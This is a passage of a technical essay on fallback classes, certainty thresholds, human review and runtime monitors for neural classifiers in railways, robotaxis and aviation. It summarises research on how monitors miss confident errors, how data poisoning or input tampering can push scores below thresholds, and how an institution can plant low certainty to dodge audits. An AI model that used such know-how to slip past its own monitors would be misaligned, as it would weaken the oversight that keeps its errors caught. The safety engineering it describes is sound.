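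The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported at least 63 manual retrievals and said that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

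Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, and 70 agents had needed half a minute for each, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The connection usually takes a quarter of a second or less in each direction, so nearly all the delay would have come from the queue.

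Outsiders can't do this calculation properly. Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of seven companies, including Waymo, had told a US senator how often remote assistants step in.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told the Associated Press that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). That seems right. Waiting at an intersection is a reasonable fallback for one car that gets a quick answer, but it is much less safe when many cars do it at once. According to a post on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

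Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need to ask less often. One decision about the outage can then replace hundreds of separate reviews, and a railway could do the same when a power failure darkens its signals. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and the 7,000 crossings don't show how safely the cars would manage without them, because Waymo didn't say how many a person had confirmed.

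### When human review pays

Review is worth its cost only if it prevents enough expensive errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, published in July 2026, gives a break-even formula for two classes, one of them rare and dangerous to miss. The highest cost per review at which review still pays is

$$C_{\text{rev}}^* = \frac{(1-\pi)\, C_{\text{FP}}\, (\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1) + \pi\, C_{\text{FN}}\, (\text{FNR}_0 - \text{FNR}_1)}{r}$$

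Here $\pi$ is the share of cases in the rare class, $C_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{FN}}$ is the cost of a miss. FPR is the share of common cases that the system wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of rare cases that it misses. Subscript 0 marks a system that decides every case with a cost-based threshold, and subscript 1 marks a system that refers a share $r$ of cases to a person. The numerator is the error cost saved per decision, so dividing it by $r$ gives the saving per review. If reviewing 4% of cases saves 0.02 per decision, each review is worth up to 0.5.

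The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. For a reviewer who is wrong at a rate of $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes

$$C_{\text{rev}} < C_{\text{rev}}^* - \varepsilon \bar{H}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average cost of getting a reviewed case wrong.

The benchmark used 15 datasets on subjects such as credit, fraud and disease. A false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 10. The system referred a case for review if its conformal set was empty or contained more than one class. With a review cost of 0.5, the average cost per decision was 0.313, compared with 0.510 for the cost-based threshold without review. As the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50, the break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Review saved money only if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

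These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's own summary table, in which the system refers 71.9% of cases. At 0.5 each, the reviews alone would cost 0.36 per decision, which is already more than 0.313. The table gives average costs of 0.021 with review and 0.340 without, and the lower figure seems to leave out the cost of reviewing. On that reading, the break-even cost is

$$\frac{0.340 - 0.021}{0.719} \approx 0.44$$

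so a review costing 0.5 would lose money. The formula is still sound, but engineers should apply it to their own data instead of relying on the reported savings. They should also check the workload. Referring 71.9% of 10,000 daily decisions at 3 minutes each would take about 360 hours.

If the system has a fallback class, the calculation must compare review with the fallback instead of the network's best guess. In the invented test, a perfect and instant reviewer would prevent all 73 needless stops among the 100 unresolved cases, so each review would prevent at most 0.73 needless stops on average.

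A reviewer who sometimes releases a train at a stop signal could easily cancel this benefit. If the reviewer misjudges a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the 27 unresolved stop signals and each error does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is $27{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Once the reviewer misjudges more than about one stop signal in 370, this harm outweighs the benefit of avoiding 73 needless stops, even if review is free. The limit is far stricter than 18% because the harm from a miss is 100 times as high.

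Someone who sees only the same washed-out picture is unlikely to be that accurate, so the control room should check how the signal is set, or the driver should look at it directly. According to the benchmark paper, reviewers also get tired and make more errors when they have many cases, so a surge can make review less accurate as well as slower.

### Letting a model choose the fallback

So far, a fixed rule outside the network has decided when to use the fallback. Engineers who use language models may instead list "other" or "ask a person" among the options and let the model choose. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested this in October with models that pick one option from a list of written descriptions.

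Each request had fifteen regular options and one fallback for all the remaining categories. The researchers tested each input in two requests. In one, the input's category had its own option, and in the other, they replaced that option with a different category, so the right answer became the fallback. They described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing its categories or by saying that it covered everything without its own option.

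One test used 500 questions, sorted into 50 categories by the kind of answer they ask for. A model called Intern-Decision classified 329 of them correctly when it could choose from all 50 categories. On these 329, with a fallback option described as "everything else", it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the correct category was listed, but only 23.1% of the time when the fallback was the right answer. For example, after "distance" was removed from the list, it classified a question about the distance from Denver to Aspen as "mountain" instead of choosing the fallback.

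Poor recognition doesn't explain the failure to choose the fallback. When Xie and colleagues told another model the correct category, it made no mistakes with regular options but chose the fallback in only 14.8% of the cases that needed it. Results varied a lot between models. Across four models and three datasets, the share of inputs for which a model got all four requests right ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%.

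A fixed mapping from class to output repaired part of the problem. The model picked one of the 50 categories, and ordinary code then looked up whether that category had its own option. The table compares this with two alternatives for Intern-Decision on the 500 questions:

| Method | Right in both requests of the pair | Needless fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the option | 21.0% | 1.4% |
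| Model's scores with a separate threshold for the fallback | 53.4% | 20.6% |
| Model classifies, code maps the class to an option | 65.8% | 22.8% |

The 65.8% is the share of questions that the model classified correctly, since the code added no errors and couldn't correct a wrong class. Thirty-five of the 50 categories belonged to the fallback, so most wrong guesses ended up there, and needless fallbacks rose from 1.4% to 22.8%.

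In another test, Xie and colleagues gave the models estimates of how well a fast and a slow system would do, and a rule for when the slow one was worth using. None of the four models chose correctly on both requests in any pair. When the researchers did the arithmetic for them, two of the models got every pair right.

These models handle text, and they were tested on categories that had no option of their own, not on low certainty. The signal reader's network might behave quite differently. Still, comparing a score with a threshold takes one line of code, so there is little reason to have a model do it.

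### Recording what happened

For each unresolved case, the system should store the images, the scores, the threshold, who or what released the train, and how long the release took. Someone should later add the true class. Engineers can use these labels to measure how often unresolved signals actually mean stop, which they need to know to compare fallback classes and to decide whether review is worthwhile.

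The labels from reviewed cases are not enough to adjust the threshold, because they cover only images that the reader found difficult. Engineers who recalibrated on them alone would learn nothing about errors among accepted decisions, so they should also label a random sample of the accepted images.

### Low certainty as a pretext

An institution can also use a fallback to avoid serving people it doesn't want as customers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review until they give up. Regulators would see few outright refusals. The lender treats these applicants differently on purpose, unlike the group differences that arise when a classifier is weaker on some inputs.

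To show that it is possible, they trained networks to give low certainty to a chosen group while still predicting the right class. For the group's training examples, the target probabilities are

$$\text{true class: } \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad \text{every other class: } \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With three classes and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the true class gets 0.43 and the others 0.28 each. The prediction stays correct, but its score is far below any sensible threshold.

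An audit of accuracy wouldn't catch this. One experiment targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. After the change, the network's overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%, and its accuracy for the targeted group went from 93.6% to 93.7%.

The manipulation does show up in the calibration, because the network is right much more often than its scores suggest. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit based on this:

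1. The institution commits to one model, using cryptography that prevents it from swapping the model later.
2. The auditor supplies labelled examples, and the institution proves that the scores it reports for them come from that model.
3. The protocol calculates the calibration error in each range of scores.
4. The auditor learns only whether the error in every range is within an agreed limit.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the model beyond what they prove. In the loan experiment, the manipulation raised the expected calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029, and the error in the affected range of scores was 0.11. In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, where the manipulation targeted white men, the error in the affected range was 0.33.

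The auditor's examples have to include the targeted people, and detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the examples. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because networks can be badly calibrated by accident. The method is also slow for images, taking an estimated 333 seconds for each photograph of a face, compared with 0.42 seconds per example for the loan data. Checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

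A dishonest institution could also pass the audit by collecting hardly any training data about a group. The network's uncertainty about those people would then be real, and its scores could be well calibrated. The institution could also pass by leaving the scores alone and setting a stricter threshold for that group. Regulators would therefore also need to see how often each group gets the fallback, how long its members wait and what they are eventually offered.

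Outsiders can abuse fallbacks too. Lorenz and others showed in 2023, in work cited by Rabanser and colleagues, that an attacker can tamper with training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback. Such an attack on a signal reader could stop trains across a network without causing any critical errors.

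## Confident errors that no threshold catches

A fallback protects the train only if the certainty score is low when the network is wrong. Suppose the signal reader misreads a red light and gives proceed a probability of 0.9999, which passes the threshold of 0.9990 derived from the cost table. A threshold above 0.9999 would catch this error, but it might still miss the next one, which could score 0.99999. It would also reject every correct prediction scoring 0.9999 or lower, which may be nearly all of them.

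Even perfectly calibrated scores can leave some errors above the threshold, so better calibration doesn't solve the problem. *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, 2022) counts these errors as overconfident too, because a system that relies on the score would not switch to a safe state.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to be less certain about images unlike any it has seen. Many common networks can even become more certain as an input moves away from the training data. They alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose engineers multiply all the values in an image by a growing number $\alpha$. In a plain ReLU network, each unit eventually stays either on or off, and the score for class $i$ becomes a straight line:

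$$z_i = a_i \alpha + b_i$$

The gap between two classes then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless their slopes $a_i$ are equal. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the higher probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling only delays this. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches the same probabilities at twice the distance.

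The calculation shows that softmax values have no built-in tendency to fall when the input is strange. It doesn't predict how certain a network will be about a photo of a cow, because real pixels have a maximum brightness and a camera can't produce images arbitrarily far from the training data.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, tested a network that was 91.9% accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 unfamiliar images from the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, and counted every answer on a Tiny ImageNet image as wrong. Without a threshold, about 54% of the answers were therefore errors.

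The top softmax value helped somewhat. It was lower for the Tiny ImageNet picture than for the CIFAR-10 picture in about 86% of random pairs. A stricter threshold steadily reduced the error rate but never brought it to zero, because some errors had the highest certainty of all. The test probably overstates the problem, since Tiny ImageNet also contains animals and vehicles, some of which the network may have named correctly.

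### Changed conditions

Changed conditions can make a threshold chosen on a calibration set too loose. Suppose the reader accepts 0.05% of stop signals as proceed in clear weather and 2% in fog. Engineers who calibrate it in summer will find a rate of 0.05%, well within a limit of 0.1%. If trains approach 5% of the year's stop signals in fog, the rate for the whole year is

$$0.95 \times 0.05\% + 0.05 \times 2\% \approx 0.15\%$$

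and about two thirds of the critical errors happen in fog. Adding the right share of foggy images to the calibration set would reveal the yearly average. But a threshold that brings the average below 0.1% could still leave a rate of well over 1% on foggy days, so the engineers need a separate limit for fog or a rule against using the reader in it.

Unlike fog, new lamps or an update to the camera's software can shift the scores without making the pictures look worse to a person. The unresolved rate may not reveal the shift either, as happened with the brain scans from a different camera, so engineers need newly labelled images to detect it.

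### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Mislabelled images can make a threshold too loose or too strict. They are more dangerous when the labellers make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose a calibration set actually contains 6,000 stop signals, and the classifier accepts 15 of them as proceed, a rate of 0.25%. The labellers worked from the same washed-out pictures and also marked ten of those 15 as proceed. The measured rate is then five errors among 5,990 stop signals, or 0.08%, and the classifier appears to meet a limit of 0.1%.

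Careless labels have the opposite effect. If the set also has 10,000 proceed signals and the labellers mislabel 20 of them as stop, even a perfect classifier will seem to misread 20 of 6,020 stop signals, or 0.33%. If its certainty on those 20 is very high, no useful threshold will meet the limit.

More images labelled in the same way would not help with either problem. The signalling system's record of what each signal showed at the time is a better source for the labels, provided the clocks are synchronised. Engineers should at least check every confident error against that record, since there won't be many.

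### Deliberate manipulation

Someone can also alter an input so that the network misclassifies it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which changing a single pixel drastically changed a network's output. The certainty score offers limited protection because it comes from the same network, so an attacker who can cause a misclassification can often raise the score too. Separate tests such as *DEM*, which counts how many altered copies of an image keep their label, catch many of these inputs but not all.

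An attacker who only wants to delay trains has an easier task, because they only need to push the certainty score below the threshold, even if the classifier still ranks the correct class first. Anything that makes the signal harder to see may do this. The stricter the threshold, the smaller the disturbance needed.

Such an attack would not appear in a safety report limited to critical errors. It is more likely to appear in the log of unresolved cases. A cluster of fallbacks at one signal in good weather would be suspicious, although a dirty lamp could also cause it. Repeated false stops are also indirectly dangerous, because staff who have released twenty trains at the same signal may release the next one without checking.

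### Predicting the first network's loss

Scholz and colleagues tried to catch confident errors by training a second network to recognise images that the first one handles badly. They used the loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the first network gives to the true class. The method has five steps:

1. Train the main network, but keep some labelled images out of its training.
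2. Run it on those images and compute the loss for each.
3. Label an image "high loss" if the loss is above a chosen limit, and "low loss" otherwise.
4. Train the second network to predict these labels from the images alone.
5. In use, show each new image to the second network first, and reject it if the prediction is "high loss".

When the main network is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. A limit just below that would catch every error, but the second network didn't learn to separate the two groups well at that limit. For traffic signs, Scholz and colleagues had to lower the limit to 0.005. The second network therefore learned to flag any image whose true class got less than about 99.5%, including many that the main network classified correctly.

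They tested the method on 12,630 photographs of German road signs in 43 classes and compared it with a plain threshold of 0.8 on the top softmax value. The error rates among accepted images follow from their figures:

| | No rejection | Second network | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all images | 9.52% | 2.11% | 2.29% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all images | 90.48% | 53.21% | 82.87% |
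| Rejected | 0% | 44.69% | 14.81% |
| Error rate among accepted images | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The second network cut the errors by a factor of 4.5, less than the "order of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The plain threshold did almost as well while rejecting a third as many images. The threshold rejected about one correct answer for each error avoided, compared with five for the second network.

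The second network's advantage is that it caught some errors at every level of certainty, while all the errors that the plain threshold let through had a score of at least 0.8. The second network might therefore work best as an addition to a threshold, rejecting only the images it flags most strongly, but Scholz and colleagues didn't test the two together.

The second network also rejected every image of three kinds of sign. If it did that to one kind of railway signal, trains would stop at every signal of that kind. Scholz and colleagues mention other work in which an improved version of the same kind of main network, with better data preparation, made errors on fewer than 1% of these signs without rejecting any, so improving the main network is probably the better first step. The second network also learns from ordinary images, so an unfamiliar image may mislead both networks.

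### Checking whether the input is familiar

Another defence is to check whether the image resembles the training data, regardless of the predicted class. One way to do this is with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild those well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The system can then output the fallback class, however certain the classifier is.

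Henriksson and colleagues proposed a set of tests for such checks. Some use sunny motorway driving as the familiar data and fog or city streets as the unfamiliar data, and others use dry daylight against rain or night. Among their measures, two are especially relevant to a fallback:

- the share of unfamiliar images that still pass when the check is so strict that it rejects 95% of the familiar ones
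- the coverage at which the error rate on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images returns to its level on familiar images alone

A familiarity check could catch the cow, and perhaps a foreign signal design, but not a mistake on an image that looks normal, such as a red light that the network misreads in ordinary low sun. An image with small changes made to fool the network may also look familiar. The check could also trigger a needless stop when heavy snow surrounds a clear green light.

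A check for unfamiliar images needs its own threshold, and engineers can only choose it using examples they have thought to collect. A check that detects fog reliably may still miss a new type of lamp.

### An independent check of the recognised object

Engineers can also check whether the object has the features that its class should have. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) does this for three German signs used in shunting yards. Each sign shows a bar between two half-circles. If the pattern is at 0 degrees, the sign means stop, and if it is at 45 or 90 degrees, the train may pass.

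In their design, a neural network finds a sign and passes on a "certificate" containing the original image, the predicted class and a box around the sign. A separate program without any neural network then checks it:

1. Cut out the box, resize it and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Find the outlines of shapes in it, and discard those that are too large or too small.
3. Look for two shapes that don't overlap and have similar areas and angles.
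4. Accept the sign only if their angle is within 18 degrees of the angle for the predicted class.

The certainty score plays no part in this, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.9999 gets the same check as any other. Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of a standard detection network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs:

| Network | False detections without check | False detections with check | Signs found without check | Signs found with check |
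|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The check removed nearly all the false detections, losing about 0.4 to 1.1 correct detections for each false one removed. It took around 0.7 milliseconds per sign. But Roßbach and Leuschel made the test images by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto views from train cabs, so the results may not hold for real signs that are bent or half hidden. They also haven't yet verified that the check follows its specification, though this should be much easier than verifying a neural network because the check is simple.

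The check does not recover the signs that the network misses, around half of them, and it can cause the train to miss more. If the train ignores every detection that fails the check, it also ignores a correctly recognised stop sign with unclear outlines. It is safer to check only the outputs that let the train move and to accept every stop sign unchecked.

When a network classifies coloured signals, the program could accept "proceed" only if the brightest area in the box is green and in the position of the green lamp. This check would catch a red light that the network confidently reads as "proceed". It would not catch a smear on the lens that makes the red light look green, because the network and the program use the same picture.

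### A safety layer that can overrule the network

Designers can also add a simple system that detects the hazard independently and can brake regardless of the network's output. Unlike a vote between two channels, this lets the simpler system override the network on one particular hazard. Engineers call the general design Simplex, which pairs a capable component that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that can be verified.

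Bansal and colleagues apply it to cars that may overlook obstacles. Their safety layer uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a conventional program that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, an obstacle 0.7 metres high is certain to be detected from 50 metres away. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within 50 metres. If the network has missed the obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

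An earlier version of the design braked for obstacles anywhere in view, which caused many needless stops. The new version uses the network's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter. It brakes for those in the car's lane, releases the accelerator without braking for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that this keeps the original guarantee if obstacle detection fails while lane detection works. They don't allow the safety layer to use any output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then make both fail.

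The condition about lane detection matters because, in Bansal and colleagues' test system, a single driving network detects both lanes and obstacles. An unfamiliar scene could spoil both outputs at once, and the safety layer might then treat an obstacle in the car's path as being in the next lane. They exclude such double failures from the guarantee, and also assume that obstacles don't move and that the sensors work.

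The safety layer detects only that an obstacle is present, so it would not help a car that misreads a speed limit or a train that misreads a signal. A railway safety layer would have to receive the signal's state by another route, such as a radio message or a transmitter on the track. It could then catch confident errors from any cause that affects only the camera or the neural network. Where such equipment exists, the camera may not be needed for safety.

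### Testing every possible input

Safety Nets remove confident errors altogether, but only for tasks with a finite list of inputs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August, built two of them for simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A large table, computed in advance, already contains the right advisory for each situation on a grid. The neural networks only have to store that table in less memory:

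1. Train the networks on every point of the grid.
2. Run them on every point and compare the results with the table.
3. Store each point they get wrong, with the right advisory, in a smaller table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. If the point is in the smaller table, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

Every mistake the network makes goes into the smaller table, however confident the network was, so the combined system gives the right advisory at every grid point. This holds even for a poor network, though the table must then be larger.

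| System | Grid points | Networks correct | Memory for networks and smaller table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (turn left or right) | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical (climb or descend) | 36 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare this with ACAS X in table form, which takes at least 4 GiB. The two Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller, so both would fit on a current flight computer, which has about 512 MB.

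The comparison is uneven because the 4 GiB table belongs to a much more detailed system. For the simplified versions, engineers could list the right advisory for each grid point in order, using one byte each, which would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and warn that a full-scale version of either would be considerably larger. The correctness at grid points is solid, but the memory saving has not yet been shown at full scale.

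The guarantee also doesn't apply to situations between grid points, where rounding may select the wrong advisory. An earlier study (2021) covered whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

The method doesn't carry over to camera images because there are far too many of them. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that Scholz and colleagues used for road signs, has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. The number of possible images is

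$$256^{3072} \approx 10^{7398}$$

The network's answers can't be checked against a table of right answers because no such table exists, so a person or a signalling record has to supply the label for each picture. Giving a new picture the label of the most similar stored one wouldn't work, because two pictures of the same signal can differ in only the few pixels of the lamp, and those pixels decide whether the train must stop. A table of known errors would correct only the exact pictures in it and leave almost every new picture to the network.

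Engineers can still exhaustively test the parts of a signal reader that take only a few discrete inputs. For example, they could check every combination of two networks' answers and confirm that the output is never less cautious than intended.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more on this subject than most regulators, but much of it is still in draft. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions for anyone proposing an AI system, including how they will detect and manage degraded performance, drifting data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. The paper treats performance monitoring as part of the evidence that a system is safe, but it doesn't mention certainty scores or set an error rate.

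*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding technical report written with the company Daedalean, includes uncertainty estimates, runtime monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in the safety assessment. The report describes a match between the inputs and the conditions identified during development as "an essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees on new data.

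In June, EASA (2026) released the latest official text, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, and opened it for comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent, so the system can't rely on handing doubtful cases to a pilot. According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft has separate objectives for estimating in advance how well a model will perform on new data and for verifying this afterwards. They add that the available mathematical bounds are too loose to meet the first objective for large networks.

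EASA is also preparing regulations and published its first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had yet to respond to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A company using a certainty threshold with a familiarity check would therefore have to make its own case that the combination is sufficient.
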